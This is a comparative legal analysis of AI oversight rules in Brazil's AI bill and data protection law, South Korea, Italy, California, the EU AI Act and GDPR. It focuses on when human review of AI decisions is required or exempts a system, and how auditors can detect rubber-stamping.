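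Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party has proposed a bill that would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. It would regulate models based on what they can do, whereas Article 2(4) covers systems based on where people use them.

The ministry is preparing its own reform. A working group began drafting amendments article by article in September, and the ministry aimed to move ahead in the fourth quarter, according to *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026). The group is also reviewing the main issues in the members' bills and may offer alternative versions of articles on which opinions are sharply divided.

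There may be little room for new duties. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reported that on 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body, decided that changes to AI rules for businesses should focus on clarifying existing standards instead of adding obligations. The committee made an exception for cases where AI misuse creates a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing law can't handle. An amendment confirming that a bank "provides" the AI it uses to assess loans would fit this policy well. Jeon's bill would be harder to justify, because it would extend the duties to software that may not be covered now.

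## Brazil's AI bill: rights for people affected and duties for high-risk systems

The EU and South Korean laws mainly impose duties on businesses. Brazil's Bill 2,338/2023 also gives rights to the people AI affects, including a right to have a person review some decisions. It isn't law yet, and the Chamber of Deputies could still change it. The most complete settled version is the text the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 and revised nine days later (Senado Federal, 2024). The Senate renumbered several articles, so older commentary may cite different article numbers.

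The bill deals with human oversight in three layers.

| Layer | Systems covered | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Principles (Article 3) | All AI within the bill | "Effective and adequate" human supervision throughout the system's life, considering its risk |
| Rights (Articles 5 and 6) | Some rights for all AI, others only for high-risk AI | Information, privacy and non-discrimination for everyone; explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk AI |
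| Oversight duty (Article 8) | High-risk AI | Overseers who can understand the system and intervene in it |

The bill covers all AI except private, non-economic use by individuals, AI used solely for national defence, services that only store or carry data, and research and testing before release. Tests in real conditions must still comply. The bill's definition of AI is close to the EU's, so the spreadsheet that adds up points probably falls outside it.

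The oversight principle in Article 3 applies to both a song recommender and a diagnostic tool, but it doesn't specify who should supervise them or how. A court might use it to interpret the rest of the law. It would be a weak basis for penalising the company behind the recommender, because the bill imposes the specific oversight duty only for high-risk systems.

### Which systems trigger the right to human review

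Anyone affected by AI, whatever its risk, would have a right to know that they are dealing with it. The right to human review applies only to high-risk systems. For those, Article 6 lets people:

- get an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction
- challenge any of these and ask for a review
- have a person review decisions, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

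The second right covers recommendations and predictions, but the third mentions only decisions. Suppose the recruitment firm's software ranks an applicant 400th and no recruiter opens the application. The applicant can challenge the ranking, but the firm might respond by rerunning the software and argue that a ranking isn't a decision. That argument looks weak, since nothing else determined the outcome for this applicant. A regulation could usefully settle whether such a ranking counts as a decision.

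People could enforce these rights before the competent authority or in court, individually or as a group. Neither M-25-21 nor Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act gives people an enforceable right of this kind.

Under Article 23, public bodies that use high-risk AI must also give people easy and effective access to human explanation and review of decisions that have relevant legal effects or significantly affect their interests. Companies that run public services have the same duty. The article doesn't repeat the qualification about the state of the technology, so a public hospital would find it harder than a private employer to argue that human review isn't feasible.

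The bill requires case-by-case review most clearly for real-time biometric identification in public spaces. Article 13 bans this use except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or recapturing fugitives. In those cases, the responsible official must review the software's inferences.

### What an overseer must be able to do, and when oversight can be dropped

Under Article 8, human supervision should prevent or minimise risks to people's rights and freedoms, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. The people supervising a system must be able to understand and interpret it, make decisions about it and intervene, and to give priority to managing risks and irreversible effects. Regulations would supply the details. The article doesn't mention automation bias or a stop button, although the power to intervene presumably includes stopping the system.

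It also doesn't specify which organisation must appoint the overseer. The bill separates developers, roughly the EU's providers, from "applicators", roughly its deployers. Article 18 requires the deployer to document how much human supervision contributed to a system's results. The recruitment firm might therefore have to record whether a recruiter had read an application, and a rejected applicant could use that record to challenge the decision.

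Supervision isn't required if it is demonstrably impossible or would involve disproportionate effort. The organisation must then adopt effective alternative measures, which might include extra testing or regular outside audits. "Impossible" should rarely apply to system-level oversight, because somebody can switch off almost any software. A small firm with 50,000 applications to screen could much more easily argue "disproportionate effort", and Article 8 doesn't require it to get a regulator's approval first. This exemption is broader than the EU's proportionality rule.

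This waiver applies to the supervision duty in Article 8, not to the separate right to human review in Article 6. A firm that has stopped supervising its software could still be required to have a person reconsider a rejection.

Regulators could relax the rules in other ways. Article 1 provides for simplified regimes for innovation and for public-interest projects, and it does not exclude high-risk systems from either. Sector regulators could loosen or waive some governance duties, depending on an organisation's role in supplying or using the AI.

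### The high-risk list

Article 14 has 12 entries. The table shortens them.

| Area | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Safety devices for traffic, water, electricity and similar networks, under several conditions |
| Education | Deciding admissions; decisive assessments of progress; monitoring students, except solely for security |
| Employment | Recruitment and screening; promotion and dismissal; evaluating performance and behaviour |
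| Essential services | Eligibility for essential public and private services, and granting, reducing or withdrawing them |
| Emergencies | Classifying calls and setting priorities |
| Courts | Helping judicial authorities investigate facts and apply the law, if individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law are at risk |
| Vehicles | Autonomous vehicles in public spaces, if they could pose a significant risk of injury |
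| Health | Assisting diagnosis and medical procedures, if there is a significant risk to people's physical and mental integrity |
| Policing | Searching large datasets for patterns of behaviour and profiles |
| Official investigations | Assessing the credibility of evidence; predicting offences from profiles |
| Biometrics | Recognising emotions |
| Borders | Assessing whether people may enter Brazil |

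Two entries need redrafting. The infrastructure entry refers to a risk of interrupting essential services "in an illicit or abusive manner", which, read literally, could exclude software that accidentally cuts off a city's power. The entry on official investigations covers predicting offences from people's profiles, but Article 13 bans AI that assesses people's traits or past behaviour to estimate their risk of offending. An agency could reasonably ask whether its software is high-risk or illegal.

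Credit scoring is the most important omission from the high-risk list. Idec, a consumer group, called this a gap in the bill in May 2024 and wanted credit scoring classed as high-risk (Idec, 2024). Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, nevertheless confirmed in his *Complementação de Voto* that July that systems for assessing how much debt people can take on were off the list. A regulator might still treat bank credit as an essential private service, but a lender could point to this history. The EU and South Korea both name credit or loan assessment in their rules.

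A listed use isn't high-risk if the AI is an intermediate technology that doesn't influence or determine the result, or if it performs a restricted procedural task. Converting CVs to a standard format would probably be exempt. The bill has no equivalent of the EU's rule that a system that profiles people always stays high-risk.

Organisations also wouldn't have to document their classification beforehand. Under Article 12 they "may" carry out a preliminary assessment, which counts as good practice and could earn them benefits such as priority treatment in conformity assessments. Regulators could demand an assessment or reclassify a system after hearing the organisation's defence. But if a firm wrongly thought its software was low-risk, regulators might not notice until somebody complained.

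### How a regulator could extend the list

The bill would create a national system of AI regulators, with a central authority coordinating the sector regulators. Under Article 15, this system could add new high-risk uses by considering the probability and severity of harm and at least one of ten criteria:

1. unlawful or abusive legal effects, with worse access to public or essential services
2. high potential for material or moral damage, or for unlawful discrimination
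3. significant effects on vulnerable people
4. how far the damage is reversible
5. a record of significant damage
6. a lack of transparency or auditability that makes the system much harder to control or supervise
7. high potential for systemic harm, for example to cybersecurity
8. the extent and probability of the risks, considering mitigation and expected benefits
9. significant risks to physical, mental or social health
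10. possible harm to the development or integrity of children and adolescents.

Regulators would first have to allow public participation, analyse the impact of the change and plan a transition period. Sector regulators could specify which uses within the existing entries aren't high-risk, so the list could shrink in practice as well as grow.

The sixth criterion fits awkwardly with the waiver in Article 8. A system that people can barely supervise is more likely to be classified as high-risk, but its operator also has the best argument that supervision is impossible. For these systems, the main safeguard would have to be the requirement for "effective alternative measures".

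### How senators narrowed the scope

The original version, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), included a right to human determination and participation in AI decisions, whether or not the system was high-risk. By July 2024 the stronger rights applied to high-risk systems and to any others with "relevant legal effects". In November Gomes removed those other systems and limited human review to high-risk AI, arguing that this would make the law more predictable and keep its burdens proportionate to risk. A loan refusal might have qualified through its legal effects even though credit scoring wasn't on the list, so the two changes matter more together than separately.

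Amendment 145, a separate proposal that was rejected, would have required companies to ensure human review of algorithmic decisions affecting workers' rights. According to the news outlet Brasil de Fato, the final negotiations removed most of the worker protections in Article 58, including human review and measures against mass layoffs. Gomes explained in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) that the text should offer minimum guarantees and guide public policy while the government developed the subject further.

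Workers kept some human review because employment stayed on the high-risk list. The committee rejected Amendment 140, which would have deleted that entry. Someone rejected for a job or selected for dismissal by software would still have the rights in Article 6. The gap is more likely to affect workers when software assigns their shifts or delivery jobs without evaluating their performance or behaviour.

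The November draft classed large-scale content recommendation, such as that used by social media, as high-risk if it aimed to maximise people's time online and could pose significant risks to fundamental rights. The committee removed this entry on 5 December. Gomes called it too generic and said its imprecision could harm freedom of expression. The committee also deleted a criterion about risks to information integrity and democracy, which a regulator could have used to put recommendation systems back on the high-risk list. Brasil de Fato attributes the cuts to a deal, made under pressure from the opposition, that let the bill advance.

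Regulators could still try to add these systems through the criteria on children or vulnerable people. A platform would answer that senators deliberately removed them, and that Article 77 now guards against readings of the law that restrict free expression. The committee did accept one of the critics' arguments and kept the list open to additions, partly because a closed list would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses nobody had thought to include.

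### What became of Amendment 130

Senator Mecias de Jesus filed Amendment 130 on 8 July 2024. It would have removed AI used in the administration of justice from the high-risk list if a person supervised it. Software that recommended how a judge should rule could then have avoided the high-risk duties because the judge made the final decision.

Gomes rejected the amendment in November. In *Complementação de Voto*, Gomes rejected Amendments 130 and 131 together, arguing that human supervision doesn't necessarily reduce a system's risk and that operators may rely too much on AI results without questioning them properly, which could lead to wrong or unfair decisions if the data were biased or the algorithm didn't suit the case. The argument is sound and applies well beyond courts.

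Amendment 130 was not among those the committee accepted on 5 December, and the text the Senate passed five days later has no such exemption. However, the high-risk entry for court AI excludes systems that help with administrative work, such as scheduling hearings, and covers other systems only if they pose a risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law. A tool that suggests criminal sentences should meet that condition, but one that assesses small commercial claims might not.

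### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) records four votes against the bill in the Senate, though some accounts describe the vote as unanimous. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. A special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The year ended without a vote, as Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) reported.

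In December 2025 the government sent Congress a companion bill, 6,237/2025, to set up the regulatory system. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create federal executive bodies or give them new tasks, so the Senate's provisions on the regulators were open to legal challenge. The companion bill also matters for which systems count as high-risk, because the high-risk list depends on regulators to clarify and update it.

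The Chamber did not vote on 27 May 2026 as planned. In June its president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*). The Chamber appears not to have voted by early December. Barbieri Advogados had predicted that if the bill was not approved by August, it would probably wait until 2027.

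Under the Senate's text, most provisions would take effect two years after the law is published, and fines could reach 50 million reais per infraction, according to *Senado aprova Projeto de Lei que regulamenta uso de IA no Brasil* (2024), by the law firm Loeser e Hadad Advogados. If Congress finished in mid-2027, most of the law would take effect in mid-2029.

A separate consumer bill might create a right to human review of automated decisions sooner. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved the bill, including this right, in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill still has to pass Congress.

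### What applies meanwhile: Article 20 of the data protection law

Brazil's General Data Protection Law, Law 13,709 of 2018, already covers some AI decisions. Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and are based solely on automated processing of their personal data. It expressly includes decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. The company must also explain its criteria and procedures on request, except for trade secrets. If the company withholds information as a trade secret, the data protection authority can audit the system for discrimination.

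The reviewer doesn't have to be human. The law originally required review by a natural person, but President Michel Temer removed those words through a provisional measure in December 2018. In 2019 Congress tried to restore human review, while letting the data protection authority adjust the requirement to a company's size and the volume of data it handled. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, and Congress let the veto stand. He argued that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups, and would reduce the supply of credit.

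| | Article 20 today | Article 6 of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those based solely on automated processing of personal data | Those of high-risk AI |
| Human reviewer | Not required | Required, subject to context, risk and the state of the technology |
| Credit scoring | Expressly covered | Not on the high-risk list |
| If a person makes the final decision | Article 20 probably doesn't apply | The system can still be high-risk |

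A lender can therefore answer a request for review by having a second program check the first. That may catch a data-entry error, but it is less likely to help someone whose circumstances neither program takes into account. The recruitment firm could more easily avoid Article 20 if a recruiter made each final decision, but its defence would be weak if the recruiter approved every ranking without looking at it. Patients are better protected, because the Federal Council of Medicine's resolution already leaves the final decision to the physician.

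The Senate's bill would fix this for job applicants but probably not for borrowers. Unless regulators or the Chamber added credit scoring to the high-risk list, a person denied a loan by software could still rely only on Article 20, which does not guarantee human review.

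## Sector rules that reserve a decision for a human

The resolution from Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine is a sector rule that names a decision and the person who must make it, so nobody has to assess a system's risk to know whether the rule applies. If software in a Brazilian hospital suggests an antibiotic, a physician must decide whether to prescribe it, however reliable the software and however mild the infection. (Executive Order 14110 also went field by field, but it only told departments to write documents.)

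The table compares four such rules. The first comes from the Conselho Federal de Medicina's *Resolução CFM n° 2.454, de 11 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026), the next two from the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), and the last from the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024).

| Rule | Decision | Who must make it | Systems covered | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
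| Brazil, Resolution 2,454/2026 | Diagnosis, prognosis, prescription and any other medical act | A physician | AI in medicine, including systems already in use | Professional discipline, plus any civil or criminal liability |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | Decisions in prevention, diagnosis, care and choice of treatment | Members of the medical profession | AI in healthcare | None in the article |
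| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 15 | Interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, issuing rulings | A magistrate | AI in judicial work | None in the article |
| California, SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional | AI, algorithms and other software for reviewing requests for care | Administrative penalties for each failure; a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |

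### Brazil: the physician's final authority

Article 18 of the resolution, in force since August 2026, lets a physician accept or reject any of the software's suggestions. Article 19 lets the physician switch the software off, and protects those who depart from its advice as long as they follow technical and ethical standards. Hospitals also may not set targets or policies that override physicians' judgment. Without that protection, a hospital could leave physicians formally in charge while penalising anyone who disagreed with the software too often.

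Physicians must assess AI output critically, note in the patient's record that they used AI to support a decision, and report relevant failures. Patients have a right to know when AI plays a significant part in their care, and they can refuse it (Batista, 2026, *Paciente pode recusar IA no atendimento médico?*). Article 11 seems to go further and require an explanation of any use of AI. Read literally, that would include the software that books appointments.

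Article 5 of the resolution forbids physicians to delegate the communication of diagnoses, prognoses or treatment decisions to AI "without due human mediation". This is narrower than some summaries suggest, including TozziniFreire's, which describes a ban on AI communicating them directly to patients. The resolution doesn't define mediation. If a hospital's app automatically sends a patient an AI-written explanation of a biopsy, the physician has probably broken the rule. If the physician has read and approved the message, there is a reasonable argument that this counts as mediation. The Federal Council settles doubts that regional councils raise, so it could clarify the point. Until it does, a cautious hospital would have a physician deliver any serious diagnosis.

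The resolution also has risk levels, which determine how closely a medical institution must monitor and audit a system but don't change who makes the medical decision. Scheduling software, for example, is low-risk, while software that directly influences life-or-death decisions is high-risk and needs continuous monitoring. The medium level rests partly on the assumption that a physician will catch the software's errors, so human supervision can reduce the monitoring a system needs. The resolution also includes an "unacceptable" level but doesn't define it, as the law firm Machado Meyer points out in *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications*.

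Regional medical councils enforce the resolution. In June 2026 the Federal Council launched an AI system to help them inspect medical practice, and the Council expects 30% more inspections over two years, according to the Jornal de Uberaba's *CFM lança sistema de IA para ampliar fiscalização do ato médico*. However, the resolution's sanctions apply to physicians, and Machado Meyer call the Council's authority over the development, governance and oversight of AI "questionable". A software company with no physicians on its staff may therefore face little risk of penalties under the resolution.

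### Italy: doctors and magistrates

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, is the first comprehensive national AI law in an EU member state, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025). Article 7 allows AI to support healthcare decisions but always leaves the decision to medical professionals. Patients have a right to know about the use of AI, but the article doesn't mention a right to refuse it.

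Article 15 requires a magistrate to decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what rulings to issue. In Italy, magistrates include prosecutors as well as judges. Software can therefore recommend a sentence to a judge but can't impose one. This requirement doesn't cover court administration, where the Ministry of Justice sets the rules for AI. Until the EU AI Act is fully implemented, the ministry must also authorise any testing or use of AI in the ordinary courts.

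It is harder to tell where support ends and the decision begins. Suppose software summarises 3,000 pages of evidence and leaves out a bank statement that contradicts a witness. The judge still assesses the evidence and signs the ruling, but never sees the statement, which might have changed the outcome. Article 15 doesn't require judges to check the originals, so compliance depends on how a court interprets "assessing" evidence.

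Neither article sets its own penalty. The law gave the government twelve months to adopt decrees on several subjects, including penalties under the EU Act and criminal liability that reflects how much control a person actually had over the AI. A hospital should check which of these decrees apply before assuming that a breach carries no penalty. Ordinary professional liability also still applies, and court rulings can still be appealed.

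Under Article 3, the law adds no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU Act, so a hospital might also argue that Article 7 has no force of its own. The better reading is probably that Article 7 regulates who may make a medical decision and leaves the requirements for the software to the EU.

### California: denials of health insurance

US health insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. SB 1120 prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. A licensed clinician who is competent in the relevant clinical issues must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. If the insurer refuses, it must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the responsible clinician.

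Most of this isn't new. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, state law already required clinicians to make these decisions, and SB 1120 extended the safeguard to software. *AI in Medicine* (2024), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, reports that the ban on software denials was also in line with federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

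The statute is less clear about approvals. One provision lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests, and the ban on software mentions only denials, delays and modifications. But another sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. That sentence refers back to a provision about denials and modifications, so automatic approvals are probably lawful. Treating approvals differently is sensible, because approving one patient's scan doesn't normally deprive anyone else of one.

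The word "delay" could cause more disputes. If software approves 800 requests immediately and sends 200 to a clinician, those 200 patients wait longer. An insurer would answer that the law requires a clinician for any refusal, and that it met the statutory deadline, normally five business days and at most 72 hours in urgent cases. That seems right, though the argument would be weaker if the software were designed to send expensive requests to the slowest queue.

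The rule doesn't apply if an insurer refuses a treatment solely because the policy excludes it, since that isn't a judgment about medical necessity. For managed care plans in Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, the new provisions on software apply only if the state gets any federal approval it needs.

### Why these rules are easier to apply and enforce

The main advantage of these rules is that the person using the software can usually tell whether they apply. A physician knows when they are prescribing a drug, and an insurer knows when it is refusing to pay for one. Neither needs to read the provider's technical documentation or predict how often the software will fail. SB 1120 also avoids most arguments about what counts as AI, because it covers any "other software tool". In California, an insurer can't leave the decision to refuse a knee operation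 to a spreadsheet that adds up points, even though the EU AI Act probably wouldn't cover that spreadsheet.

These rules can also use supervisors who already know the field. California's health plan regulator must now review plans' compliance with SB 1120 during its existing periodic inspections. Italy's federation of medical orders (FNOMCeO) sent Article 7 to its local branches under the heading "medical act" (*Comunicazione n. 92*, 2025). Those branches already had a channel to their members, which a new AI regulator would have to build.

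Professional liability gives the decision-maker a personal reason to take care. Under the Brazilian resolution, physicians remain fully responsible for medical acts that involve AI, but are protected against undue liability for failures attributable only to the software if they can prove they used the AI diligently, critically and ethically. This is easier to prove if the physician recorded why they accepted a suggestion.

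However, a professional body isn't a neutral judge of which decisions need its own members, because it has an interest in keeping those decisions for them. The Federal Council of Medicine's rule reserves medical decisions for physicians, and it would still apply if software made fewer mistakes than they did. A medical council may also know much less about auditing a model than about medicine.

### Gaps, uneven standards and general-purpose systems

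Sector rules protect people only in sectors that have them. Brazil's securities regulator set up a technology division in July 2026 whose tasks include writing guidelines on advanced computing, according to TozziniFreire, but that doesn't give investors a human decision-maker. Italy's law entitles patients and defendants to a human decision, but Article 11, on employment, doesn't reserve hiring or dismissal for a person. It requires AI at work to be safe, reliable and transparent, and makes employers tell workers about it in certain cases. If the recruitment firm operated in Italy, Article 11 wouldn't require a recruiter to decide whom to reject.

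Sector rules can also leave gaps within a sector. The Brazilian resolution makes physicians subject to discipline but not nurses or pharmacists, even though its definition of users includes other health professionals. Domingues and Urtubeny, in *Governança setorial da inteligência artificial na medicina*, list triage among the sensitive tasks that AI now supports. If a nurse uses software to sort patients in an emergency department, it may be unclear whether this is a medical act and whether a medical council can do anything about a mistake.

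Standards also differ, even for similar decisions. California specifies what a clinician must consider before refusing care. Italy requires a doctor to decide but doesn't describe how. Brazil requires critical judgment and a note in the patient's record, and lets the patient refuse AI. A company selling the same medical software in all three places would have to design for the strictest combination of these rules or keep several versions.

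These rules are hardest to apply to general-purpose systems. A physician, a judge and an insurer could all use the same chatbot but have to follow different rules, and the chatbot's provider might not have to follow any of them. The rules may also fail when no professional is involved. If someone photographs a mole and asks a chatbot whether it is cancer, no physician has delegated a diagnosis. One of the user categories in the Brazilian resolution includes members of the public with consumer health apps, but the resolution gives the councils no clear way to penalise the company behind the app.

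### One scan reader under two laws

Sector rules add to general laws rather than replace them, and both often apply to the same system. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) reminds insurers that software covered by SB 1120 may also have to meet federal rules against discrimination in healthcare. An insurer could therefore have a physician sign every refusal and still break the law by ignoring a risk that its software disadvantages disabled patients.

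The overlap is more useful in Italy. Suppose a hospital in Bologna uses AI to look for tumours in chest scans, and EU medical device law requires a third party to assess the software. The hospital then has to consider two sets of rules:

| | Article 7 of Italy's law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Why it applies | The software supports a diagnosis | The software is a regulated product that needs third-party assessment |
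| When it applies | Since 10 October 2025 | From 2 August 2028 |
| What the maker must do | Keep the software reliable, with periodic checks and updates, though the article doesn't say whose job this is | Design it so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| What the hospital must do | Leave the diagnosis to a doctor and inform the patient | Assign competent, trained overseers with the authority to act |

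The difference would matter if the hospital wanted the software to clear normal scans by itself, with a radiologist checking a sample each week. Article 14 of the EU Act might allow this, because it permits system-level oversight if proportionate to the risk. Article 7 seems to rule it out, since telling a patient that a scan shows no tumour is also a diagnosis, and a doctor would have to make that decision for every patient.

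Article 7 requires the doctor in Bologna to make every diagnosis, but it doesn't require the software to show which part of a scan it flagged or how confident it is. A radiologist could therefore be responsible for a diagnosis while knowing little about how the software reached its result. The EU Act's design requirements should give doctors more of this information, but not necessarily in 2028, because they won't apply to software already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly.

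## How systems leave scope: human review, reclassification and exemptions

An operator can remove an AI system from the scope of an oversight duty without changing the software. In several regimes, it can do this by having a person review the output. Oddly, the duty to provide human oversight then stops applying just when a human is involved.

If the recruitment firm works in South Korea and a recruiter reads every application and makes the final choice, the ranking software is generally not high-impact under the ministry's guidelines. The firm therefore has no duty under Article 34 to train that recruiter, inspect the software or publish a supervisor's name. If the recruiter gets busy and starts approving the rankings without checking them, the software probably becomes high-impact again, but nobody outside the firm is likely to notice.

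### Four ways to treat a human reviewer

The table compares four rules. The last comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

| Rule | What matters | If a person really reviews the output | If a person only signs it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's guidelines | Whether someone with proper authority substantively reviews the output and makes the final decision | Generally not high-impact | More likely to be high-impact |
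| US memo M-25-21 | Whether the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect | Generally not high-impact, according to the federal personnel office | High-impact |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | The task that the provider intends the system to perform | Still high-risk, unless the task meets one of the four conditions | Still high-risk, unless the task meets one of the four conditions |
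| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the decision is based "solely" on automated processing | Article 22 normally doesn't apply | Article 22 can apply |

In South Korea, human review is one factor among several and makes no difference in some sectors, according to Eichen. It can also be hard to assess. 김 reported that Kang Ji-won said at the November seminar in Seoul that having a human make the final decision doesn't settle a system's status. If a loan officer consults an AI score, someone still has to work out how much the score influenced the result, and Kang wants clearer criteria for that.

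The US personnel office has tried to supply such criteria for federal hiring in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), which advises agencies to look at what justifies a decision rather than who formally approves it. The AI's output generally isn't a principal basis for the decision if an official reads the application, checks it against the job's requirements and gives reasons based on it. If the official's reasons only restate the AI's, the output is a principal basis and the use is high-impact. The use is also high-impact if officials in practice approve outputs without checking the underlying record.

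Kupor applies this test even to software that scores and ranks candidates. Such software can stay outside the high-impact class if each score traces to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's own answers, and if the official would reach the same result from the source documents. That standard is demanding, but the advice also lets an official review how the software derived a score "in summary form", and lets an agency establish the accuracy of résumé screening by sampling. An agency with 5,000 applicants will be tempted to rely on these easier options and pay less attention to the instruction to review the whole application package. If the advice conflicts with M-25-21, M-25-21 prevails.

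In the EU, by contrast, adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change the purpose for which the provider supplies the system. Even under condition (c), which covers software that detects patterns in past decisions, the software should give the reviewer information about any discrepancy it finds, not just flag it.

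In the EU, the provider classifies the system before selling it, so a deployer's staff can't change the classification by becoming careless. In South Korea and the US, the same software can be in scope in one office and out of scope in another, depending on how people work. The EU's approach is more predictable but gives careful firms less credit. The recruitment firm's ranking software is still high-risk even if staff read every application, though the proportionality rule might let the firm argue that it needs few other oversight measures.

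### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person get human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

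Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so human review can exempt a decision. Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law has the same limit. A lender whose software refuses loans by itself has to satisfy Article 22, but a lender using the same software doesn't if its staff genuinely assess each application. To prevent token reviews from qualifying, European data protection authorities have advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

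The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it withheld details of the calculation as a trade secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

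The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in people's legal protection, because SCHUFA could have denied making a decision, and the lender, which did decide, might not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This test resembles "a principal basis" because both concern what the decision depended on rather than who signed it. But the Court didn't set a threshold for drawing strongly on a score. A lender that departs from the score in a quarter of cases can reasonably argue that it doesn't draw strongly on it, while one that follows the score 99% of the time would clearly struggle to. The Court dealt only with credit, but its reasoning could also extend to a company that scores job applicants for employers.

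Article 22 and the AI Act apply separately. If the recruitment firm's staff read every application, the firm can probably stay outside Article 22, but its software remains high-risk under the AI Act.

### Whether human review should earn an exemption

The argument for an exemption is strongest when a human reviewer would do most of the work anyway. If a benefits official reads the whole file and the software only suggests which pages to start with, a mistake by the software can harm a claimant only if the official also misses it. Requiring an impact assessment, monitoring and a new appeals process would cost a lot and might prevent few errors.

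An exemption for careful human review also gives managers a financial reason to keep people involved, because the money an agency saves by avoiding some of the duties covers part of the cost of the review. If the agency had to meet every duty regardless, it would save money by having its officials review less.

The main objection is that human review is largely unregulated once an agency has relied on it to exempt a system. When an agency removes a system from the high-impact class, it no longer has to follow M-25-21's rules on training operators, monitoring the system or giving people an appeal. Kupor reminds agencies that other hiring law still applies, including veterans' preference, access for disabled applicants and existing ways to challenge an eligibility decision. None of these requires an agency to check whether officials are still reading the applications.

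Conditions can also change after the assessment. A recruiter who reads 50 applications a week may, a year later, have to handle 500 a week with the same software and job title. Under the personnel office's template, agencies should reconsider a classification if the workflow changes or if an audit shows that the review isn't working as documented. That is a good safeguard, but agencies don't have to use the template.

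The timing of human review also matters, particularly for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on someone's behalf. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service told the Seoul seminar that an agent may cause harm before anyone checks its finished work, but that requiring approval at every step would remove much of the benefit of using it. Jeong suggested separating actions that need prior approval from those the agent can take alone. On that view, reviewing only the finished work shouldn't justify an exemption for actions the agent can't undo.

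Two researchers criticise the US "principal basis" test in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings calls it an extremely narrow definition. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's policy, thinks the phrase may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler finds it easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision process at all. A test based on that, however, would also cover a tool that only transcribes a claimant's phone call.

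An exemption seems justified only if the operator has to keep proving that the human review is real. In Brazil, Senator Gomes argued against Amendment 130 on the grounds that supervision doesn't necessarily reduce risk. His argument is strong against an exemption that requires only a supervisor, but weaker if the operator can show that reviewers regularly find and correct mistakes.

### How an auditor can tell real review from rubber-stamping

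No single measure proves that a review is real, so an auditor should combine several.

| Evidence | What suggests real review | Why it isn't enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers reject the output about as often as people who haven't seen it would | A low rate may only mean that the software is good |
| Time per case | Reviewers have time to read the file, and logs show that they opened it | Someone can open a file without reading it |
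| Authority | Reviewers can change a result without permission or a penalty | They may never use the power |
| Recorded reasons | The reasons cite facts from the file, including some that the software didn't mention | Someone, or another AI system, can write them afterwards |
| Planted errors | Reviewers catch mistakes that the auditor has inserted | People may take more care if they expect a test |

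Review time is the easiest to check. A recruiter who approves 400 rankings in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each application, even without breaks, which is too little to properly assess a CV and a covering letter. The auditor should look at rejections separately, because a reasonable average can hide hundreds of refusals that took a few seconds each.

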